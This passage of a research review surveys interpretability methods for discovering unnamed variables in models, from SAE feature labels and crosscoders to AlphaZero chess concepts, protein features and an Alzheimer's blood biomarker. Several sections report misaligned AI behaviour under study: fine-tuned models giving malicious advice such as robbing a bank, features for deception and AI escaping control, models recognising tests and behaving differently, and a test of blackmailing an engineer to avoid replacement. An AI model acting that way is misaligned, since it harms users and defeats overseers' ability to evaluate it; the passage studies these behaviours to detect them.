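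*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) automates this kind of testing with an agent that proposes a label, writes new prompts that should and shouldn't activate the feature, checks the results and revises the label. The agent found that one feature, originally labeled as being about "knowledge and understanding" in discussions of technology, mainly responded to informal French.

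The overall comparison is less convincing. The original label was compared with four revisions on seven measures, and a revision won for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model that wrote the labels. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would still win 80% of the time. The scores are also noisy. Two nearly identical labels for the French feature got effect sizes of 1.39 and −0.72, which means prompts written to match the second label activated the feature less than the controls did. For another feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" both got perfect scores for detection and fuzzing. The agent treats such features as having several meanings, but the test used five examples of each kind and could also have been too easy.

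Cost is a smaller obstacle than accuracy. Each refined label cost about $0.006 with a cheap model, so refining labels for 12 million features would cost about $73,000.

### Ranking by labels, contrasts and effects

The most direct method is to search the labels for a term. A search for "French" would have missed the French feature under its original label, and people can't search for concepts they haven't thought of.

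Researchers can retrieve features by contrasting prompts, without needing a correct label. Templeton and colleagues kept the features that were active on every prompt in one set and inactive on a second, similar set. For example, they asked Claude questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and removed features that were also active when they asked about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, for giving an insincere "I'm fine", and for AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity.

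Templeton and colleagues urged caution about such results. The AI-threat feature might be active because the model is explaining that it is harmless, so its activity doesn't show that the model has malicious goals. The team also found features for deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons, and steering with several of their safety-related features changed Claude's behaviour as the labels suggested. But Claude's training text contains many stories about betrayal and killer robots, so it is unsurprising that the model has such features. The team considered it more important to learn when these features are active than to show that they exist.

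A contrast can also turn up a feature that nobody predicted. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed to have complied. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they increased its activity, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget. They say they might not have predicted this feature. They found it by reading the list of features active at one position, which was short enough that they didn't need to know what they were looking for.

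FeatureFinder, the search component of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, applies contrasts on a larger scale. A user requests features related to, say, Spanish. An agent assembles groups of prompts, and statistical tests pick out features that are more active in one group than in the others. A language model then keeps only the candidates that are specific and relevant to the request. For five language families, this left 69 of 8,353 candidates. This filter makes the results tidier, but it would probably also discard a feature that separated the groups for an unexpected reason.

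FeatureFinder can also search neurons directly. In a small model of Python code, it found two of four neurons that researchers had already identified by hand. It missed another because that neuron responds to both single and double quotation marks, which were in separate prompt groups. The groups therefore limit what a contrast can reveal. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that FeatureFinder needs labelled groups and leave fully unsupervised discovery to future work.

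To rank features by their effect on the output, researchers must choose an output to study, but not a concept to look for. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and estimated how much each feature favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany". The features with the largest effects included those for Kobe Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers and California. When features were ranked by activity, the Lakers feature came 70th and the California one 97th. The ten features with the largest measured effects included eight of the top ten by estimated effect and three of the top ten by activity. The team calls this example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the same method found mostly features for the wording of the prompt or the answer.

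### A persona that fine-tuning amplified

Another option is to compare two versions of a model and rank features by how much their activity changed. The fullest example is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI paper reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

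Nothing in "bad car advice" explains why the model would recommend robbery, so the team looked for a variable that connected the two. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o before its chat training, and searched in four steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and measured the change in each feature's average activity.
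2. They ranked the features by their average increase across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features at a fixed strength. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they then adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effects.
4. They read the texts that activated these ten features most strongly.

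The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, had the tenth-largest increase in activity. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was active on attempts to make the model abandon its rules, especially by asking it to play a character without any. It distinguished these role-play prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other attempts to break the rules with an AUROC of 0.93. Adding it to the original model produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned.

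Most of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or fiction. The team proposes that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its training text, including some who give bad advice. Making one of these characters more active helps the model fit the bad-advice data, but it also makes the model show the character's other habits. To check this, they steered the original model with the toxic persona feature, and it got better at predicting every bad-advice dataset.

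The feature also gave an early warning, becoming substantially more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. But some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave a few misaligned answers with little activity in this feature, so a detector built on it would have missed them. Wang and colleagues think those answers had a different cause, related to incoherence.

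This search had a large advantage, because the team already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that revealed it. They therefore repeated the ranking without those prompts. Both versions of the model read the same 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, and the team again measured the change in activity. These are the ranks of the ten features among all 2.1 million:

| Feature | Using misalignment prompts | Using only fine-tuning data |
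|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

Someone who didn't know the model was misaligned would still have come across the four most important features by reading the top 100 in the second ranking. But they would have had to pick them out from 96 others, and steering couldn't have helped in the same way because the steering test measured misalignment. Wang and colleagues don't know how well this selection would work without a known behaviour to measure. They also note that the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the relevant features were likely to be among the largest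 changes; ordinary training changes far more at once.

The main finding has held up in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared versions of four open models and again found features for sarcasm, deception and rule-breaking characters. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the persona directions before training any misaligned model, which is better evidence that they already existed. It also argues that tests of such directions need a matched random control. The control matters most after a large search, because the best ten of 1,000 candidates will look impressive even if their effect is partly luck.

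### One dictionary for two models

Wang and colleagues applied a single SAE to both versions of GPT-4o, which works only if fine-tuning leaves the model's representations mostly intact. A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary from both models. Each feature has one activity level f but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain how researchers compare the lengths of these directions for a base model and its chat version:

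Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)]

A feature with Δ near 1 contributes only to the chat model, so chat training seems to have created it. A feature with Δ near 0.5 is about equally important in both models.

The original crosscoder design produces many false discoveries. Its sparsity penalty for each feature is proportional to

f × (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖)

Suppose the base and chat models represent a concept equally strongly. A single shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of f × (1 + 1) = 2f. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active together have a penalty of f + f, which is also 2f. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and if training produces the two separate features instead, the concept will look as if it were new in the chat model. The penalty can also shrink a weak base direction to zero even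 though the base model uses the concept.

When Minder and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, most features that appeared chat-only had one of these problems. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features, largely fixed both. Under that limit, a split pair takes up two places where one shared feature would take up one. The remaining chat-only features included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

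Crosscoders can also compare models with no common ancestor. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and steering with each changed the model's answers as expected. Nobody had specified these topics in advance, although both are easy to recognise as political bias. In a simulation with known concepts, reserving features helped the crosscoder find more real differences but usually produced more false ones too. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this trade-off worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false lead.

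They also report that, for the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety document published with the model), Anthropic compared versions of the model to track how behaviour related to recognising tests emerged during training. Such a comparison can show whether and when a variable became important.

### Forty-five among a hundred thousand

How much effort false leads waste depends on how many there are. Suppose a dictionary has 10 million features, 50 of which matter, and a filter flags 90% of those 50 and 1% of the rest. It flags 45 features that matter and about 100,000 that don't. Only about one flagged feature in 2,200 matters, so someone who read 100 of them at random would have about a 4% chance of seeing at least one that does.

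Filtering again can help. If a second filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 40 real features and 1,000 false ones would remain, and a third would leave about 36 real features and ten false ones. But filters that rely on the same labels make the same mistakes. If a feature's label is wrong, a keyword search and a language model that judges relevance will both misjudge it. Combining different kinds of evidence is safer. Wang and colleagues first ranked features by change in activity to narrow 2.1 million down to 1,000, then used steering, which measures a feature's effect instead of the texts that activate it.

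### Rankings without a list of worries

A search for "deception" or "fraud" returns features that resemble what the researcher already had in mind. It has the same limitation as a probe, with a search term in place of labelled examples. The other rankings also need something chosen in advance, but it isn't always a variable:

| Ranking | What someone must choose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
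| Search terms | A concept | Anything unnamed or mislabelled |
| Contrasting prompts | Two groups of inputs | Variables equally active in both groups |
| Effect on the output | An output and an alternative | Variables that don't affect the chosen cases |
| Change between versions | Two models and some inputs | Variables equally important in both models |

For a model that forecasts bank failures, the more promising choices are to rank features by how much they move the forecast across thousands of banks, or to look for features that changed as the model's forecasts improved. Neither requires a theory of why banks fail. However, averaging effects over all banks would favour familiar variables such as size and debt. A variable that decides the forecast for only a few banks might stand out only if features are ranked by their largest effect on any one bank.

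The measure of change also affects which features are found. If the toxic persona feature existed before fine-tuning, a crosscoder might class it as shared by both models, and someone who read only the features unique to the fine-tuned model would miss it. Ranking features by change in activity revealed it because fine-tuning had made it more active.

The list of worries can still influence which features are selected when someone reads the results. "Toxic persona" and "sarcastic advice" stand out in a list of 100 labels because people already know they are bad. An unfamiliar variable might have a dull or confused label, and a reader looking for something alarming would skip it. One way to avoid this is to test every feature near the top of the ranking, even those whose labels make no sense.

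## Discoveries confirmed outside the network

A feature with a puzzling label becomes much more credible if it leads to a prediction that people can check without the network. In a few fields, researchers have found something unfamiliar inside a model and then looked for it in human experts' performance or patient data. These cases are the most direct evidence that searching a network can teach people something new, though some of the variables were less new than others.

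### Chess factors without names

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes and still found many human concepts in its network. The probes' accuracy typically rose over the first ten of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off or fell, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something that wasn't on the researchers' list. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with 50% to 65%.

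McGrath and colleagues looked for the missing variables with non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels. At each layer, the network has 256 numbers for every square of the board, none of them negative. The method stacks these rows for many positions into a table Z and approximates it as

Z ≈ ΩF, with no negative entries in Ω or F

Each row of F is a factor, a pattern of 256 numbers that might represent one variable, and Ω gives the amount of each factor on each square. Factors add together and can't cancel each other, so each one tends to be a separate part of the activation.

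An earlier version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), describes 36 factors for each layer, or 720 in all. One first-layer factor showed the player's diagonal moves, but only up to three squares away. A third-layer factor counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. Perhaps 36 was the wrong number of factors, the values for a square no longer described that square, or the factors were too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier layers.

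One probe of AlphaZero's network predicted the score that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, gives to a position. Among the probe's largest errors, the researchers found 12 where it favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. They suggest that AlphaZero's network looks ahead through an exchange of queens, while Stockfish's score leaves this to a separate search. They hadn't set out to find this, and examining a probe's errors requires labels only for a variable that researchers already know.

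### From a preferred plan to a concept

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught people some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts. They assumed that a concept is a direction in activation space and that AlphaZero's plans depend on such concepts.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching a tree of possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with a worse line from the same tree. If z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of each line, they looked for the vector v that has the smallest

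‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, so the method favours vectors with few nonzero entries. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece. The team also added worse lines that branched off later, because more constraints leave fewer accidental solutions. (A vector of zeros satisfies the inequality as written, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher by some margin.)

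They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. A concept that explains such a disagreement probably emerged late in training, when the program was already very strong.

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them twice. The first filter, teachability, tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. For each one, the team collected prototypes, which are positions where the concept's vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They chose an earlier version that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of the prototypes, and tested it on the rest. This filter removed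 97.6% of the concepts.

Training on prototypes improved the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This was also true when the test positions were random, so some of the benefit may come from prototypes being better teaching material in general.

The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions of variation in each set of activations. They then measured how well k directions from each set could rebuild the concept vector:

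novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do. It doesn't prove that the concept is absent from human games, let alone that no grandmaster has thought of it.

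### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

The final test involved four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles built from the prototypes, with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. No one told them which puzzles shared a concept or what any concept meant. These are the numbers of puzzles they solved:

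| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the evidence of improvement overwhelming. But by the usual formula, eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors, which is still decent evidence. A cruder test that ignores the size of each change gives weaker evidence, since eight or more gains in ten changes would happen by luck about 5% of the time.

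It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have realised that these puzzles had strange answers and started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas. A control group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle the question, as a similar control did for the machine student. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

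One puzzle shows how hard such a concept is to name. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough that White could later sacrifice the queen and stand better, whereas without it the same sacrifice would lose. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination was new, and even the researchers weren't sure what this puzzle had in common with others for the same concept. The grandmaster who studied that concept still improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, so people can apparently learn a variable from examples before anyone can describe it.

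### Proteins that the databases describe incompletely

Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences rather than text. Biologists have labelled many parts of these sequences, but the labels are far from complete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short functional patterns had only about 350 entries as of 2025, because finding each one by experiment takes a lot of work. A feature with no matching label could therefore represent real biology that nobody has catalogued.

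*InterPLM* (2024) used SAEs to extract features from ESM-2, a protein language model. Some features matched known annotations and could fill in ones missing from databases. If a feature is active on nearly every protein with a certain label, an unlabelled protein that also activates it may have the same property. That would be a new fact about the protein, but it concerns a property biologists already knew about. Other features were coherent but matched no existing annotation, and *InterPLM* describes some of them as potentially new protein motifs. These are closer to unanticipated variables, but a consistent sequence pattern doesn't by itself establish a biological function.

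Laboratory experiments could confirm some discoveries outside the network. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studied a model trained to predict how well nanobodies (small antibody fragments) withstand heat. Features associated with high melting temperatures corresponded to known causes of stability, such as certain chemical bonds, and to amino acids that nobody had previously linked to it. A researcher could test one of these amino acids by replacing it and measuring the melting temperature again. The result would be stronger evidence than a correlation in existing data because the experiment changes only the suspected cause.

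### An unexpected signal in blood

The most prominent biomedical example is *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in January 2026. The paper examined Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente had trained on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. The classifier was trained on data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

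Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so Goodfire expected methylation to matter most. Probes showed that the model's activations encoded both the methylation and the length of each fragment, but they couldn't show which of these the classifier used. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the last layer and estimated each feature's effect on the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

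This suggested a test that didn't need Pleiades. Goodfire calculated seven simple measures of fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome. Of these 2,478 candidates, it kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90% of 100 resamplings of the training data, and used them in an ordinary logistic regression. It built similar classifiers from other properties and tested them all on 25 people from a separate study:

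| Information used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The new group differed in age, in how doctors made the diagnosis and possibly in how laboratories handled the samples, so testing on it is better than testing on a held-back part of the original data. The final classifier also failed to detect Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51), which suggests that it wasn't responding to neurodegeneration in general.

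With only 25 people, though, the intervals overlap too much for us to be confident that fragment length works better than methylation. Goodfire also warns that length might reflect how samples were collected rather than the disease, and says validation in larger groups is under way. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering such a model, which seems premature.

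Fragment length was also a known variable. Cancer researchers already use it, and Goodfire had included it among its probes. The SAE provided a reason to try it on Alzheimer's before many other properties that might have mattered. Goodfire fairly describes this as "hypothesis triage".

### What makes people click

Text data with a recorded outcome allow a similar approach. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the three steps of HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025:

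1. A language model turns each text into an embedding, and an SAE converts the embedding into a list of feature activations.
2. A statistical method selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as how many people engage with a headline.
3. Another language model compares texts that strongly activate a selected feature with texts that don't activate it at all, and describes the difference in words.

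Each description is then a hypothesis about the outcome. Peng and colleagues list some of the concepts these SAEs learned. The concepts for headlines include protests, economic inequality and direct requests. In speeches from the US Congress, where the outcome was the speaker's party, one feature responded to criticism of Congress for failing to act.

A search through a large dictionary will select some features that fit the outcome by luck, so researchers need to test the hypotheses on new headlines. The test should use the written description instead of the feature, for example by asking a language model which headlines concern protests. If headlines that fit the description still get more clicks, the hypothesis no longer depends on the SAE. A wrong label would usually fail this test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) likewise treats SAE features as hypotheses for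 formal statistical testing, and its SAE learned them from a separate collection of texts.

Even a correlation that holds up on new data can be uninteresting. One of the congressional features responded to mentions of North Dakota, which might predict a speaker's party only because of who represented the state at the time. The 2026 follow-up to HypotheSAEs lets researchers account for variables they specify, such as the speaker's state, when selecting features.

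### Which beliefs could face the same checks

Checks made outside the network can show whether a variable matters in the world, but not whether the network uses it. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63% of a protein model's strongest attention links connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review warns that this doesn't prove the model relies on the structure for its predictions. Goodfire has some evidence on both questions, because it estimated which features affected the model's diagnosis and then tested fragment length without the model.

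For a general model, the easiest beliefs to confirm would be about things that happen often and have clear outcomes, such as loan defaults, machine failures or responses to a treatment. Beliefs about rare events take much more data to confirm. Suppose 2% of banks normally fail in a given period, and a hidden variable doubles the risk to 4%. Researchers would need about 1,100 banks with the variable and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They must also be able to measure the variable without the model, as they could with fragment length.

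In music, there is no obvious outcome to measure. *Discovering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* found SAE features for familiar musical concepts, but also patterns with no clear counterpart in music theory or even in ordinary language. Later work in the same line, *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025), says only that such patterns deserve further investigation. Researchers could play people examples of one pattern and test whether they learn to recognise it in new pieces. Success would show that people can hear the pattern, but not that it matters to the music.

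Teaching people could also help with a general model's unnamed beliefs, but they would have to be scored differently than in the chess study. That study scored people on whether they chose AlphaZero's move, which is reasonable because AlphaZero plays better than any human. If a forecasting model had a false belief about banks, people who studied its forecasts might learn to share it, so they would have to be scored on which banks actually failed. Analysts could study banks that strongly activate an unnamed feature and then forecast failures among banks they hadn't seen. If their forecasts became more accurate than those of analysts who had studied random banks, they would have learned something true from the feature, even if none of them could say what it was.

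## Testing a discovered belief when no answer key exists

Analysts can check a suspected warning sign of bank failure against the list of banks that failed. No such list exists for a model's beliefs about its own situation. For example, a developer knows which conversations are tests, but not which ones the model believes are tests.

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief that it is being tested. It matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Developers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions being tested, which can miss many cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, version 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for version 4.5.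 But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

### Three changes that should move the reading

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and used a grader to check the descriptions for signs that the model thought it was being tested. They flagged a transcript if at least one description showed such signs. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

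This shows that the grader reads descriptions well, but the descriptions may still not match what the model believes. To test whether they do, the team made three changes that should strengthen or weaken the belief, and checked whether the NLA's reading changed in the same direction.

First, they compared 16 evaluations with real use. The NLA flagged two of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. They took this 4% as the approximate noise level and found readings above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. However, with only 50 coding transcripts, the true noise level could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a reading just above 5% could be noise. The two false alarms also suggest that the NLA sometimes responds to evaluation as a topic.

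Second, they steered the model by subtracting its activations on an ordinary prompt from those on a matching prompt that said it was being tested, then adding the difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, steering toward test awareness raised the NLA's reading and steering away lowered it. This check is weaker than it seems because the NLA was reading activations to which the researchers had just added the idea of a test.

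Third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. A formal chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The reading fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The model's own words provided something like an answer key in only one place, a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The reading failed there. The NLA detected awareness of being tested in fewer transcripts than the model expressed it in. Sampling may explain part of the gap. If a remark about being tested takes up 30 tokens of a 3,000-token response, 50 random tokens will include part of it only about 40% of the time. But the NLA's descriptions didn't mention testing even at tokens right next to the remark. A low reading is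 therefore weak evidence that the model suspects nothing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the measure isn't calibrated and recommend using it only for comparisons. A reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The percentages are especially hard to interpret because a single description that mentions testing is enough to flag a transcript. If descriptions mentioned testing at 0.1% of tokens, independently of one another, this rule would flag 5% of transcripts, and at 1% of tokens it would flag 39%.

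Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA to asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, because a follow-up question lets the model piece together clues it hadn't noticed before, and because the model might lie. They acknowledge that a verbalizer could also infer more than the activation contains, but expect this to be less of a problem because the verbalizer sees only one activation.

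### Suspicion or formatting

Šekrst and Geld object that these three checks would give the same results if the NLA were detecting something else that distinguishes tests from real use, such as artificial prompts or benchmark formatting. Some of the descriptions that counted as awareness were about format, such as one in which the model was thinking through a question in the style of GPQA, a well-known science benchmark. A model can recognise the style of a question without believing that anyone is testing it.

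More tests of the same kind wouldn't settle whether the readings reflect belief or formatting. Suppose belief, formatting and noise are equally likely explanations at the start, and each of the three predictions has a 90% chance of coming true if the readings reflect belief or formatting, and a 50% chance if they are noise. After three successes, the probability of noise falls to 8%, but belief and formatting are tied at 46% each.

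Linear probes for evaluation awareness have the same problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes distinguished evaluation prompts from real user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model tested. A comparison with random probes showed that an arbitrary direction would not do as well. But the evaluation prompts were maths problems and trivia questions, which look different from ordinary chats. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that probes trained on such data may detect only layout and give false confidence.

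A better design varies format and context separately, so that some test questions look like chats and some real requests look like exam questions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that a study by Devbunova still found a genuine signal about context when the training data separated the two this way. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that the wording of the training prompts also matters, because different prompts announcing an evaluation produced probes that ranked models in different orders. Averaging over many announcement prompts can fix this, but testing each probe on more examples can't.

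### A model that marks its own suspicion

Donnelly and colleagues made an answer key by training Qwen3.5-27B to signal when it believes it is being tested. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe this. Further training removed most discussion of testing from the model's written reasoning but kept the sign in its answers.

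The sign responds strongly to what the prompt says about testing. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers when the prompt didn't say whether this was an evaluation, 94.3% when the prompt said it was, and none when the prompt said it wasn't. The requests were the same each time, so their format can't explain the difference. But when the prompt didn't say either way, the sign mostly followed exam-like questions and appeared in 99.7% of answers on one multiple-choice benchmark. This model seems to treat formatting as a reason to suspect a test, so in ordinary use the effects of formatting and suspicion can be hard to separate even in principle.

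Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They tested linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words by estimating its average effect on later layers. Across four sets of prompts, the median AUROC of the best version was 0.66 for linear probes, 0.63 for activation oracles and 0.72 for the Jacobian lens. On one set, all three tools were close to chance. An auditor without labels should expect lower scores, because they couldn't know which version of each tool would do best. The study didn't include NLAs.

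One of the probes also shows that a direction can push a model toward a belief without revealing when the model already holds it, so a successful steering test doesn't establish that the direction works as a detector. The probe's direction came from contrasting prompts about evaluation with prompts about real use. On conversations with real users, adding this direction at several layers raised the rate of the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.9%. But as a detector on the same kind of conversation, the direction had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing.

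This answer key is imperfect because the model was trained to produce the sign and might sometimes suspect a test without producing it. A tool that correctly detected the suspicion would then be marked wrong.

### Editing a reward into a penalty

Changing a supposed belief and watching what the model does gives stronger evidence when the edit doesn't mention the expected answer. In the experiment with a formula that rewarded even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and used the edit to make a steering vector. This vector made Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often than a random vector did. Each vector was an average over five descriptions of the same activation, and they repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions, so the result doesn't depend on a single description.

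The random vector rules out the possibility that adding any vector of the same size would have worked as well. This matters because tiny numerical differences in the computation could change the choice between odd and even.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice but question whether it is a belief. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers bring a penalty. Steering would have the same effect whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward one kind of answer.

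Two further controls would help. Researchers could make vectors of the same size from irrelevant edits, such as changing "even" to "large", to test whether the effect is specific to the reward. They could also rewrite the formula so that it penalises even numbers, and compare the resulting activation with the one produced by steering. If the two were similar, steering would at least have put the model into a state that it also enters naturally. The second control is harder for an unfamiliar variable, because nobody knows how to write a prompt that changes it.

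### When an edit works for the wrong reason

An edit can produce exactly the predicted output by switching on a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, its internal values h₁ and h₃ both equal x, while h₂ is always zero. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃.

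Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in part of its activation from a run on 5. The researcher copies only the component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the copy adds 2 to each:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 after the edit | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

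The edit changes the output from 1 to 5 without touching h₃, the only component through which the output depends on the input. The network ignores h₁ and never uses h₂ on its own, but the edit takes a difference in h₁ and moves half of it into h₂, where it affects the output. The result could mislead a researcher into thinking they had found where the network stores its input.

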